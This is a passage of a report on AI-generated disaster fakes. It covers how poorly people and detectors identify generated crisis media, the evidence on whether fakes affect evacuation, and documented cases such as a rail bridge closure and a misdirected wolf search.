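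Nobody knows what share of disaster clips is AI-generated, and the accuracy of accusations that a clip is generated depends heavily on that share. About 73% of accusations would be right if half the clips were generated, but fewer than 3% would be if one in a hundred were.

A verdict of "real" is wrong less often, but it adds little information. In the one-in-ten example, the person calls 681 clips real, and about 34 of those (5%) are generated. A clip the person calls real therefore has a 95% chance of being real, up from 90% before the person judged it.

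A resident who has learned to distrust dramatic footage will dismiss many true warnings along with the fakes. Even if no one falsely claims that real footage is fake, this has the same practical effect as the liar's dividend.

### Detectors on video and pictures

Liang and colleagues also tested seven conventional detectors on RA-Bench, using programs trained to find the statistical traces that generators leave in images or motion. They measured performance by AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated clip a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing at random scores 50%.

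On older public tests, the seven detectors had AUCs of 67.6% to 98.6%. On RA-Bench, their average AUC was between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. The first range covers individual detectors and the second covers averages, so they aren't quite comparable, but the drop is still large. The best single result on RA-Bench was 72.1%. In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, the AUC was below 50%, meaning the detector tended to rate real clips as more fake than generated ones. Of the six detectors with scores on the same older test, the one that ranked second there fell to sixth on RA-Bench. The best detector also changed from one generator to another, so an agency couldn't rely on a published ranking to choose one.

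AUC doesn't measure performance at a particular cutoff between "fake" and "real", so the researchers also set each detector to wrongly flag no more than 5% of real clips. At that setting, the detectors caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the generated clips on average. Flagging 5% of clips at random would have caught 5% of the generated ones.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, did a little better when the researchers asked them whether a clip was real. The best of the ten, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 63.4%. This is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real items accepted, so random guessing would score about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled nearly everything real.

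The last group was models that developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to detect AI video. One of them, Skyra, reached a balanced accuracy of about 69%, but it relied heavily on the time labels that came with the frames. When the researchers replaced these labels with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its score fell to about 54%.

These fine-tuned models then failed almost completely on clips altered to simulate sharing on social media. The researchers applied the simulation to 150 of the real clips and their generated versions. The models caught 46.0% of the generated clips before the alterations and 1.4% afterwards, because they had begun to label almost everything real. The simulation combined every change the researchers tried, so the models may do better on a clip that has been shared only once. A clip that has spread widely enough to worry an emergency manager has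 probably been altered many times.

Results are better for still images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many alongside false claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised image detectors averaged a balanced accuracy of 58.0%, and all ten did worse than they had on older tests. Eight general-purpose models, several newer than those in RA-Bench, averaged 73.1%. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified 60.0% of the AI images and wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the photographs.

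Part of that success comes from knowledge of events rather than from examining pixels. One of the images showed the Hollywood sign on fire, like the best-known fake of the 2025 Los Angeles fires. The Chinese model Kimi K3 rejected it, citing the sign's survival and irregularities in the letters and flames. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it, citing lighting and terrain consistent with a real fire. A model can know that a landmark survived only after someone has reported it, so this advantage would be smallest in the first hours of a disaster. Also, somebody had already exposed the fakes in the collection, and the real photographs came mostly from credited professionals and archives. A shaky phone picture taken in the rain might set off more false alarms. The chatbots that people asked about the Huntingdon train attack did much worse than one would expect from these figures.

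### Short written posts

Text contains even fewer clues for a detector. For CrisisFake, Zhou and Zhan took 3,000 real posts about nine disasters, including Hurricane Harvey and an earthquake in Mexico, and made three more versions of each, for 12,000 texts in all. For the first, a language model corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation. For the second, they reduced the post to a list of facts, such as "earthquake, Philippines, magnitude 7.2, 82 deaths", and a model wrote a new post from the list. For the third, a model added fear, sadness, anger or hope to that AI-written post. They labelled the original and proofread posts as human and the other two versions as AI.

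Two of the three detection methods measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. This works best on long passages, and the posts averaged only 13 to 17 words. The third method was to ask a language model whether a person or an AI had written the post. In 7% of cases, the AI-written post was identical to the proofread human one, so no detector could have told them apart.

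Across fourteen combinations of method and model, AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, where 0.5 is chance, and twelve fell below 0.5. When the researchers set the thresholds to keep false alarms to about 5%, the best combination caught 3.6% of the AI posts. OSM-Det, a detector trained on social media posts, also performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.521. At its normal setting, it flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones.

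Zhou and Zhan then retrained the final step of OSM-Det on posts from other disasters, and its AUROC rose to 0.817. To test whether it had learned to recognise AI writing, they built a crude classifier that ignored wording and used only seven surface features, including length, hashtags and leftover retweet markers. This classifier scored 0.784 at separating the original human posts from the plain AI ones, while the retrained detector scored 0.733.

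Some of those features were accidents of how the researchers built the dataset. The retweet marker appeared in 10.8% of the AI posts and none of the human ones, because cleaning the AI posts had removed the account names but left the marker. A fake plea for help in a real flood would not have this trace. When the researchers removed the surface features from all the texts and retrained the detector, its score on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594. The experiment used one fairly small text generator, and there is little reason to think posts from the far stronger models of late 2026 would be easier to detect.

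The table applies the one-in-ten sum to each of these tests. The last column is the share of "AI-generated" verdicts that would be right.

| Who or what judged | Material | AI items caught | Real items wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts if one item in ten is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Liang and colleagues | Crisis video | 60.3% | 22.8% | 23% |
| Viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues | General video | 57% | 36% | 15% |
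| Reddit users in Elmas | Mostly photos | 79.8% | 33.1% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Yu and colleagues | Circulated images | 60.0% | 1.6% | 81% |
| OSM-Det in Zhou and Zhan | Disaster posts | 39.0% | 37.8% | 10% |
| Retrained OSM-Det, strict setting, in Zhou and Zhan | Disaster posts | 28.1% | 1.7% | 65% |

OSM-Det's 10% is no better than picking posts at random. The Reddit users caught more fakes than the students did, but they flagged so many real pictures as fake that their verdicts would be no more trustworthy. A low rate of false alarms matters most here, and only two rows have one. In those rows, one judge still missed 40% of the AI images and the other missed 72% of the AI posts, and both results would probably be worse in a live disaster, for the reasons above.

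### AI-written pleas in rescue data

This weakness matters for social sensing, because the software that finds damage reports and pleas for help in public posts sorts them by subject. VictimFinder, a program that researchers developed using posts from Hurricane Harvey, identifies rescue requests with an F1 score of 0.919. (F1 combines the share of requests that a program finds with the share of its picks that are right, and 1 is perfect.) It is designed to recognise rescue requests, and a fake plea that names a street and a number of children on a roof is worded like one.

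Zhou and Zhan describe hypothetical scenarios in which false content misdirects responders. An invented plea for help from a plausible address could add a stop to a rescue route. Many such pleas could look like a cluster of people in trouble and draw boats or medical teams away from a real cluster. False reports of collapsed bridges or shortages could distort the maps and estimates that responders use to plan deliveries.

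Discarding every post that a current detector flags as AI-generated would also discard rescue requests from real victims. Zou and colleagues mapped 824 rescue requests from Hurricane Harvey. If OSM-Det had wrongly flagged these at the same rate as it flagged the human-written posts in CrisisFake, about 311 would have been discarded.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text couldn't show whether a message is true. Someone trapped by a flood may use a chatbot to polish a plea for help or translate it into a language that rescuers read. The plea is genuine, though AI wrote some of the words. CrisisFake offers some reassurance about light editing, since proofreading barely changed most detectors' scores, and even the retrained detector could hardly distinguish proofread posts from the originals (AUROC 0.504). But the researchers didn't test translation or full rewriting, the kinds of help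 that a frightened person writing in a second language is most likely to want.

It makes more sense to judge a post's claim than to try to tell whether AI generated the post. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) proposes a system that sorts crisis posts by type and then assesses how plausible each claim is, whereas most earlier systems treat every extracted claim as equally likely. The design also allows for outside data. Staff could use such ratings to decide which reports to check first, but shouldn't use them to decide which to ignore, because a good fake is plausible and some true reports from real disasters are very implausible.

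### Checking place, time and source

Fact-checkers have settled many cases in the past few years with evidence from outside the picture, such as the early date of the exploding dam clip, the terrain around Trishuli Bazaar and the account behind the Pacific tsunami compilation. This evidence doesn't depend on how good the generator was, so it should remain more reliable than counting fingers as generators improve. Watermarks and signed information about a picture's origin also help, but many files have neither.

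To check where footage was filmed, people can compare its buildings, roads and hills with maps and satellite images. Journalist's Toolbox's *Image, Video Verification Tools from a Recent OSINT Training* describes an exercise with Google Earth, which keeps older images, so users can see what stood in a place before an attack or a flood. A generated street usually can't be found on any map. The method is weaker where Google has blurred an area. Most of the free satellite images the guide suggests instead have low resolution, so they may show a flooded valley but not whether a particular bridge is standing. During a storm, clouds may hide the ground completely.

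The quickest way to check the date of a picture or video is a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of the picture or of a frame from the video. It is worth doing before checking for AI, because old images passed off as new make up much of what people call fakes, as an expert told National Geographic. Even a flawless AI detector would not catch real footage of a 2022 flood captioned with today's date. Finding no earlier copy proves little, because a clip made an hour ago would have none, whether it was generated or filmed. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, also warns that Google puts its own AI results at the top of the page, and those can be wrong.

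Checking the source means finding out who posted something first and whether they could have been there. KQED points out that X sells its blue check marks, so a check mark doesn't make an account reliable. Searching for names that appear in a clip can also help. Bellingcat's *Separating Fact from Fiction on Social Media in Times of Conflict* (2023) describes a viral video, captioned as being about deaths in Ukraine, in which a reporter stands in front of body bags and one of them moves. A quick search for the reporter's name showed that he had never reported on such an incident.

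Independent views of the same scene are the strongest evidence that a clip is real. A flooded main street appears in videos from people who don't know one another, on road cameras and perhaps in satellite images. Independence matters more than the number of clips, because one person can generate the same flood from several angles, and reposts of a video add no new evidence. But the lack of a second view doesn't show that a clip is fake. Few residents could post anything when Hurricane Melissa cut the power in Jamaica, and the first person to film a collapsed bridge may be the only one there.

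Nobody seems to have measured how quickly or accurately people can do these checks during a disaster. The Reddit study suggests that few people try. Elmas found that about 70% of the reasons users gave for their guesses relied on how the item looked or sounded, while only 4% involved tracing it to its source. Tracing appeared 4.3 times as often in the forum's summaries of its own discussions, which suggests that groups recognise it as good evidence once somebody has done it.

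How much checking is worthwhile depends on who is doing it. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who examined the Afghan earthquake pictures, advised National Geographic's readers that if a suspicious image appears only on forums and social networks, "you should probably just ignore it." That is sensible for someone deciding what to share, but a rescue coordinator can't follow it, because the pleas from Houston in 2017 also appeared only on social media. For a coordinator, a doubtful report is a reason to call a number, send a drone or ask a neighbour.

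After Hurricane Helene, a librarian at Virginia Tech told the Augusta Free Press that people should pause when a picture stirs a strong reaction, then search for a description of it with the words "fact check". This helps only once a fact-checker has published something. Mercado (2026), in *How to fact-check during and after a disaster*, recommends deciding before a disaster which sources to trust, starting with the local emergency management agency. The agency can tell someone deciding whether to leave home if an evacuation order covers their street, so they don't have to work out whether a video of a burning hillside is real.

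## Do the fakes change whether people heed warnings and evacuate?

There seems to be no documented case in which someone stayed at home, fled or ignored an official warning because of AI-generated content. It may have happened anyway, since people who decide not to leave rarely tell anyone which videos they had watched. Fakes that make a danger look small could delay people who need to leave, and fakes that exaggerate it could send people who were safe at home onto the roads. People who know that fakes are common could also doubt a genuine warning. The evidence for these effects is indirect, and most of it comes from research that didn't involve AI.

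### A fake tornado in North Dakota

The closest case is from Belcourt, North Dakota. During severe weather on June 2, 2026, residents saw a fake picture on social media, apparently made with AI, of a tornado near the town. *Charges Uncertain After Fake Tornado Picture Stokes Fear in Belcourt* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the picture caused panic and a flood of calls to emergency management. Someone also sent it to news outlets. Jenna Parisien, the emergency manager for the Turtle Mountain area, said the real weather had made the picture more believable, and she thought it was meant as a prank.

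The calls show that people took the picture seriously enough to check it. That is ordinary milling, and a sensible response to a doubtful picture. Cunningham doesn't mention anyone who took shelter or left home. Anyone who did go down to a basement probably lost little, given the weather that day.

### Fakes that make the danger look smaller

The clips that played down Hurricane Melissa and Grok's claim that Hawaii was safe are probably the most dangerous kind of false content, because they give people a reason to stay, which most of them would rather do. Nobody measured what the people who saw them did next, but there is good experimental evidence that false reassurance spreads easily and keeps people from leaving.

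Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020), in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, had 2,480 people play a 75-second online game in 108 groups. Each player started with $2. A "disaster" might strike at any moment, and anyone still in the game would lose everything. Players could pay $1 to leave at any time. Those who avoided a disaster also earned 10 cents for every other player who had made the right choice, so players had a reason to pass on good information.

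The researchers told one random player in each group whether the disaster was coming. Everyone else relied on four neighbours, who could send only "Safe" or "Danger". Another 168 people played alone.

Of the 152 people who played alone and knew nothing in advance, 57% never left, even though nobody was reassuring them. The disaster struck in half of the games, but players didn't know the odds. At those odds, staying was worth $1 on average and leaving was worth a guaranteed $1, and the bonus made leaving slightly better.

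When a disaster was coming, players who could talk to others left less often than solitary players in six of the eight kinds of group the researchers tried, and no more often in the other two. Connected players who did leave also took longer. In groups of 20, they took an average of 30 to 32 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for people playing alone.

A rush of false "Safe" messages slowed evacuation. Within ten seconds, about 40% of the players in a 20-person group facing a disaster were telling their neighbours that all was well. "Safe" messages spread faster than "Danger" messages, and whether a message was true had no detectable effect on its speed. Each "Safe" message from a neighbour cut the rate at which a player evacuated by about 40%. A single "Danger" message had a larger effect, but players sent far fewer of them. In 20-person groups that faced a disaster, players finished with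 an average of 47 cents, compared with $2.90 if everyone had left in time.

The researchers also ran the game in classrooms with about 160 people and asked them to explain what they had done. Some had sent "Safe" without any information because they assumed no news was good news. Others knew which neighbour had the inside information, but took a repeated warning from that neighbour as a sign of doubt and didn't pass it on.

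*Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) re-examines half of this data, from the 1,240 players whose groups were arranged in a ring. When a disaster was coming, between 72% and 95% of the first messages said "Safe", and the share was highest in the largest groups. Krishna, Shirado and colleagues built a computer model in which people favour good news and go quiet when their neighbours seem to disagree with them.

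In simulated networks of 1,000 people, with equal numbers of early messengers on each side, only 38% to 43% of people came to believe a true warning. That fell to between 24% and 31% when the people who knew the truth were the most reluctant to speak up. The model's results resembled the game's except in the smallest groups, but this is weak support for the model because some comparisons used only three or four games, so only a large mismatch would have shown.

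The players in these experiments made up the reassurance themselves, with no AI or planted false messages involved. AI fakes may therefore add little, because people produce plenty of false comfort without them. But people might also be very ready to believe a realistic video of a calm beach. The game can't show which is right, because it had no version with planted fakes.

The experiment also differs from a real disaster in ways that probably make people look more reluctant to evacuate than they are. The players were risking only $2, and the researchers acknowledge that a more serious threat would probably persuade more people to leave. There was no siren, forecaster or evacuation order, only an anonymous player who knew the truth. In a hurricane, people can also see their neighbours loading the car. The researchers tested something similar by letting players see who had left, but connected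 players were still less likely overall to evacuate than solitary ones.

In a follow-up study, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (Shirado, 2022), 2,786 people played a similar game, most of them for four rounds. When a disaster came in the first round, about 80% failed to leave. Connected players were about as unlikely to leave as solitary ones (19% to 21% left, against 23%), so the harm from talking to others is less certain than the 2020 result suggests.

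Players learned with practice. By the fourth round, the share who left when a disaster was coming had risen by 22 percentage points among people playing alone, and by 47 points in groups where people could see how others had done and then choose whom to listen to. People who live on a hurricane coast may learn which neighbours to trust in the same way. But most people face a serious evacuation too rarely to get that much practice, and they can't check the track record of a stranger who posts a video.

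The best field evidence also involves no AI. As Hurricane Irma approached Florida in September 2017, some conservative commentators, including the radio host Rush Limbaugh, suggested that the media were exaggerating the storm. In *Political storms* (2020), Elisa Long, Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla combined location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas with local results from the 2016 presidential election. They estimated that 34% of likely Trump voters in Florida evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. There had been no such gap in earlier hurricanes. The gap remained among people who lived within 150 metres of each other, so distance from the sea alone doesn't explain it.

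The phone data can't show who had heard the commentators, and something else that year could have contributed to the gap. Still, 11 points is a large difference. The commentators were speaking to an audience that already trusted them, and an AI clip from an unknown account lacks that trust, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect.

Research on ordinary rumours is weaker. Hilberts and colleagues conclude that misinformation in disasters prompts "inappropriate actions", but most of the nine studies they reviewed analysed posts rather than what people did. Eight of the nine used Twitter. Two surveyed people, one with 561 respondents affected by the Kerala floods and the other with 133 students in Japan. The review's search dates from April 2024, before nearly all the AI fakes described here.

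### Fakes that make the danger look bigger

Most AI disaster fakes exaggerate the danger, so needless evacuation is probably the more common harm. In Kerala, households fled after false messages about a dam, though AI was not involved. Evacuating can itself be dangerous. When people left the Houston area before Hurricane Rita in 2005, dozens died on the way, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire.

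Nobody has reported an AI fake changing whether people heeded a warning or evacuated. York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies* warns that misinformation can lead to "unnecessary or delayed evacuations" but gives no example of either. It does describe an early case in which the British Columbia Wildfire Service had to warn residents about AI-generated fire images. Comments showed that some viewers had thought the images were real, but that doesn't mean they would have evacuated because of them.

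After the Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025, an AI-generated video of waves approaching a Japanese coast got more than 39 million views, according to Digital Watch's *AI-generated video misleads as tsunami footage in Japan*. The largest wave in Japan measured 1.3 metres, but the country had issued real tsunami warnings and people were already evacuating as a precaution. Anyone in a warning zone who moved to higher ground after seeing the video was therefore doing what the authorities had asked.

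An exaggerated fake does harm by misleading people outside the warning area, who may block roads that others need. It might also lead people inside the area to dismiss the next warning as overblown, if they expected a huge wave and saw a small one. Forecasters have worried for decades about a similar "cry wolf" effect from false alarms.

Research on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings is mixed. Fadurudeen cites two surveys. Lim and colleagues surveyed the south-eastern United States and found that people in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they would take shelter. Trainor and colleagues found that people had little idea how often their local warnings proved false, but were less likely to take protective action in counties with more false alarms.

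Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied deaths and injuries rather than survey answers in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They found that tornadoes killed more people in places with higher false alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

People evidently don't stop listening after a few false alarms, the way forecasters had feared, but a poor record over many years may lead to more deaths. These studies all looked at official warnings that proved wrong. A page like Life In Indiana, which posted the invented storms, isn't part of the National Weather Service's record, so a fake forecast should damage trust in the service less than a real false alarm. This no longer holds if people can't tell who sent the warning, and many see it only as a screenshot.

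The network game also gives some reason to think that people resist exaggeration. When no disaster was coming, connected players were less likely to leave than solitary ones. Their neighbours dissuaded them with the same "Safe" messages that did so much harm when the danger was real.

### Doubt about real warnings

The liar's dividend is the hardest of these effects to observe because it comes from fakes in general rather than any particular one. Beaty argues that it can also make people hesitate when a genuine warning arrives, but he offers no data, and there seems to be no study of whether people under a real evacuation order suspected the order was AI-generated.

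Official alerts are partly protected because an alert that sounds on every phone in the street at once doesn't look like a stranger's post. People are more likely to have doubts afterwards, when they look for confirmation and find footage they no longer trust. Someone who dismisses a real video of a flooded bridge will look for other confirmation. The most likely result is therefore more milling (seeking confirmation before acting) rather than an outright refusal to leave.

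The best test of the liar's dividend comes from politics. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The false denial won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but largely failed when it was shown on video. It didn't reduce general trust in the media.

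The experiments offer some reassurance about disasters, since they suggest that people don't dismiss video evidence just because someone calls it fake. But they took place before tools such as Sora made realistic video easy to generate, and people may trust video less now. The politicians also had supporters who wanted to believe them. In a flood, a resident might similarly want to believe that the pictures are fake because leaving is expensive.

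In three experiments reported in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, Bünzli and Eppler (2026) showed 2,580 American adults a message calling for climate action. Some saw only the text, while others also saw an AI-generated picture of a city or coast hit by a disaster, either as a simple illustration or in a realistic style.

Realistic pictures made people more afraid, sad, guilty and despairing than simple ones did. They also made people feel pressured, which led to anger and counter-argument. In the first two studies these reactions roughly cancelled out, and the realistic pictures didn't make people significantly more willing to accept sacrifices such as higher fuel taxes.

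The third study, with 1,494 people, looked at suspicion. Some participants saw a realistic picture without a label and then said whether they thought it was a photograph. Others saw the same picture labelled as created by AI. The table compares each group with people who saw only the text. The first two columns give the study's estimates on seven-point scales. The last gives the average willingness to make sacrifices, which was 4.8 in the text-only group.

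| What people saw and believed | Feeling of being pressured | Trust in the sender | Willingness to make sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, taken for a photograph | +0.33 | No significant change | 4.9 |
| Picture, suspected to be AI or unsure | +0.68 | −0.62 | 4.3 |
| Picture, labelled as AI | +0.60 | −0.60 | 4.6 |

The drop from 4.8 to 4.3 among people who suspected AI could reflect the liar's dividend, but suspicion may not have caused it, because the researchers didn't choose who would be suspicious. People who already disliked climate campaigns may have been quicker to call the picture fake. The researchers controlled for age, gender and political orientation, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

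The labelled group gives a cleaner comparison because people were randomly assigned to see the label. Those who saw it trusted the sender less, but the drop in their willingness to make sacrifices was small enough to be due to chance.

Evacuating is also very different from supporting a fuel tax. People who support a climate campaign give something up for everyone's benefit, whereas people who evacuate are saving themselves and may overlook a clumsy picture if the river is rising. The finding about trust is the most likely to apply to evacuations. An emergency agency may lose some credibility if it illustrates an accurate warning with a picture that looks AI-generated.

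### Does hesitation cost lives?

Commentators often say that AI fakes endanger lives. Beaty writes that "in an emergency, hesitation costs lives," and Bittle describes the confusion after disasters as "putting lives at risk". The argument for this claim is stronger than the evidence for it.

People check a warning before they act on it, and they now do much of that checking where fakes circulate. Corrections tend to come late. Beaty cites research in which viral posts got half of their engagement in under two hours, and a 2018 MIT study in which false news reached people up to six times faster than accurate news. Even a tiny effect would matter because warnings go to so many people. Suppose an evacuation order covers a million people and fakes persuade one in a thousand of them to stay. If the storm kills one in a hundred of the people persuaded to stay, ten people die.

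An ordinary study would not detect those ten deaths. If about half of people evacuate anyway, researchers would need to compare two groups of nearly four million people each to have a good chance of detecting a change of one person in a thousand. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence against the claim, though it isn't evidence for the claim either. The figures in the example are invented.

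Figures are missing at every step, starting with how many people at risk saw the fakes. The AI tsunami clip had 39 million views and the compilation that Elmas traced had 11 million, but these are worldwide totals that can count the same person more than once. No platform seems to have published how many viewers were in a warning area, or whether they watched before or after they had to decide whether to evacuate.

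There is also no comparison group for the viewers. Many people stay put whatever they see. More than half of the likely Clinton voters in Florida didn't evacuate for Irma, and more than half of the solitary players in the network game stayed without receiving any messages. So if a man who died at home had watched a clip of jet-skiers the night before, that wouldn't show that the clip kept him there.

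The effect of AI is also hard to separate from that of other falsehoods. Misleading footage of Hurricane Melissa included old clips that used no AI, and the commentators who dismissed Irma didn't use AI either. The MIT study covered tweets about news in general, posted before generative AI was widely available. In the network game, true and false messages travelled at similar speeds, but good news spread faster. If that holds in a real storm, a true all-clear would spread faster than a true warning, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

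Hesitation isn't always a mistake. The people in Belcourt were right to phone before acting. Telling people to act immediately on every warning they receive would make exaggerated fakes more dangerous. People save time when they can quickly check a warning with an accurate source.

Researchers could fill some of these gaps with existing methods. They could show people in a hurricane zone a realistic warning along with a false claim, randomly presented as an AI video, recycled footage or plain text, and ask when they would leave. Comparing their answers with those of a group that saw only the warning would measure the effect of the false claim, and comparing the three formats would measure how much AI added. Because this experiment would measure only intentions, studying behaviour would also require phone-location data like that from Irma and a platform's records of where and when a fake had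 circulated.

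## Have the fakes disrupted rescue work, transport or aid?

Fakes have caused disruption in a few cases, and the best measured is from the railway in Lancaster, England. Late on December 3, 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District. Nobody reported damage, but a picture spreading on social media seemed to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, which carries the main line to Scotland over the River Lune. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025).

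The bridge was sound, but the closure lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*. The disruption was small, but the evidence for it is unusually good because the organisation that stopped the trains has explained why. Network Rail also complained of the cost to taxpayers and the extra work for its front-line teams, but gave no figure for either.

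The evidence that AI made the picture is weaker. CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's note from two weeks later, describes the image's origin as unverified and adds that nobody had opened a formal investigation. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, called the image AI-generated in a written answer to Parliament on December 22 but didn't explain how he knew. Misbar's account relies partly on a chatbot's opinion, which is weak evidence given how chatbots handled the fake picture of the Huntingdon train attack a month earlier. AI is still the most likely tool, but someone could have made the same picture with ordinary editing software, and Network Rail would have stopped the trains either way.

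Four months earlier, a similar fake in Queensland, Australia, had caused much less trouble. On August 16, 2025, hours after a magnitude 5.6 earthquake, someone posted a picture on Facebook of a road bridge hanging in a river and wrote that the road between Maryborough and Hervey Bay was closed. Wise (2025), in *Shaky claims about 'collapsed' Qld bridge spread after quake*, identified the bridge as the Saltwater Creek Bridge, about 8 km north of Maryborough. The local council's flood webcam there, which publishes a picture every 30 minutes, showed the bridge standing. Whoever made the fake apparently altered one of the webcam's pictures, probably with AI. Days later the same user announced that a construction team from China had rebuilt the bridge in four days, so the original post was probably a joke.

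There is no report of anyone closing the road or sending a crew, and anybody with a phone could check the webcam. The Queensland Reconstruction Authority, which oversees disaster recovery in the state, warned that such images "waste critical resources in emergencies" but gave no example of resources wasted because of this one.

A webcam might not have settled the Lancaster case so easily. It was dark, and a picture that clearly shows a bridge that has dropped into a creek may not show a crack or a slightly displaced rail, either of which could derail a train.

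### Why stopping the trains was right

Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public, according to an answer by Lord Hendy reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). For such reports, staff caution drivers, stop trains and send someone to look, while checking the report against what drivers have seen, CCTV and the systems that monitor the structure.

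A simple sum shows why they don't wait for proof. If the line stays open, the expected loss is the chance that the damage is real multiplied by the loss if it is. If the line closes, the operator pays the cost of closing whether or not the damage is real. Closing is therefore right whenever:

chance that the damage is real > cost of closing ÷ loss if the damage is real

In an invented example, closing the line for 90 minutes costs £100,000, and a train running onto a broken bridge would cost £50 million, counting deaths and injuries. Closing the line is then worthwhile if the chance that the picture is genuine is above 0.2%, or one in 500. A controller who thinks the chance is 2% should still close the line, because the expected loss from keeping it open is £1 million, ten times the cost of closing it.

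If a railway closed the line for each of 50 pictures like this one, it would spend £5 million and prevent one £50 million accident. The other 49 closures, costing £4.9 million, would prove unnecessary. The railway would still be right to close the line each time, even though this lets someone who takes a minute to type a prompt make it spend £100,000.

Faster checks would reduce the damage from each fake. If staff could confirm within nine minutes that the bridge was sound, and the cost fell in proportion, each closure would cost £10,000, a tenth as much. The threshold for stopping trains would also fall, to one in 5,000, so controllers should then stop them for even more doubtful reports.

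A large number of fakes would create a different problem. If only one such picture in a thousand were genuine, the chance of real damage would be 0.1%, which is below the original threshold. Controllers who had only the slow check ought then to keep the trains running, but sooner or later they would ignore a genuine picture.

Rescuers who respond to a fake mainly lose time. A boat crew searching for an invented victim can't reach a real one, so a coordinator with few crews needs better evidence before sending one than a coordinator with crews to spare.

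### Misdirected searches and call-outs

The clearest case of an AI image misdirecting a search involved an escaped wolf in Daejeon, South Korea. On April 8, 2026, a two-year-old male called Neukgu dug out of his zoo enclosure. The AI image, which seemed to show him trotting through a road junction, spread widely, and the city government and major news outlets shared it, according to The Star's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026).

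According to Asia Business Daily's *I Did It for Fun*, city officials also texted residents a disaster alert warning that the wolf had gone towards the junction, and used the picture in their briefings. Teams that had been searching the hills near the zoo moved to another district.

The evidence of AI use is also much stronger than in Lancaster. Police traced a man through CCTV and records of his AI use, and arrested him. They allege that he used ChatGPT to add the wolf to a street photograph and posted the result in a company group chat, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1484*. He said he did it for fun, according to the title of the Asia Business Daily article.

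The wolf stayed free for nine days. It isn't clear how many hours the teams lost in the wrong district, or whether they would have caught him sooner by searching the hills. But the case shows how false content can get into a genuine alert without anyone hacking the system. An authorised sender issued the alert through the normal channel, but the officials who wrote it had believed a fake.

In 2025, firefighters in Manila went to a reported truck fire in the Parola district and found that the photo was AI-generated (*Firefighters tricked by AI-generated photo of burning truck in Manila*, AI Incident Database, 2025). The crew would have been slower to reach a real fire nearby, but no such fire is on record. Police in Qinghai also responded to an invented emergency, searching for a man who had only pretended to be in the Yellow River.

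None of these three cases happened in a natural disaster, and that is probably not a coincidence. On an ordinary day, a fire crew notices when it is sent out for nothing. In a flood, crews often find nobody at an address because the people have already left or a neighbour has picked them up, so a fake plea for help would be hard to recognise. Fakes may therefore misdirect crews in disasters more often than the record suggests, but that is a guess.

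The evidence from actual disasters is mostly general statements, such as the OECD summary's claim that AI-generated content disrupted emergency work in the Chinese floods of July 2026. After the Nepal flood the following month, the government asked Meta and TikTok to remove AI-generated videos, misleading posts and fraudulent donation codes. OECD's *Nepal Urges Meta and TikTok to Remove Harmful AI-Generated Flood Content* (2026), which software wrote from news reports, says all three together hampered relief efforts, so AI's effect can't be separated from the rest. There also seems to be no documented case of a rescue team acting on an AI-written plea that software had picked out of social media.

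### Time spent on corrections

Fakes also take up the time of people who have to deny them, even when no crew is sent out. In Queensland, the council and the state authority each had to post a correction about the same bridge. Emergency managers in Belcourt, North Dakota, had to handle a large number of calls about a tornado that didn't exist. Bittle reports that rumours now spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up.

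Nobody seems to have counted the hours press officers spend correcting fakes. The disruption also depends on when a fake appears. Two weeks after a storm, a correction may take only an hour of a press officer's time, but during the storm that hour could delay evacuation notices, which in a small county the same person may write.

### Relief work after Hurricane Helene

The best-known case of false information interrupting aid happened in western North Carolina in October 2024, and AI had little to do with it. The false claims were mostly ordinary text, including claims that FEMA was refusing to help people or withholding supplies.

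On Saturday, October 12, FEMA learned of a possible threat to its staff. The Hill's *FEMA temporarily pauses aid in parts of North Carolina over reported threats* describes pauses in Ashe and Rutherford counties. It also cites a Washington Post report on an email from a federal official passing on FEMA's advice that all federal responders leave Rutherford County immediately. According to the email, National Guard troops had met two trucks of armed militia who were "out hunting FEMA". Staff were back by Sunday afternoon.

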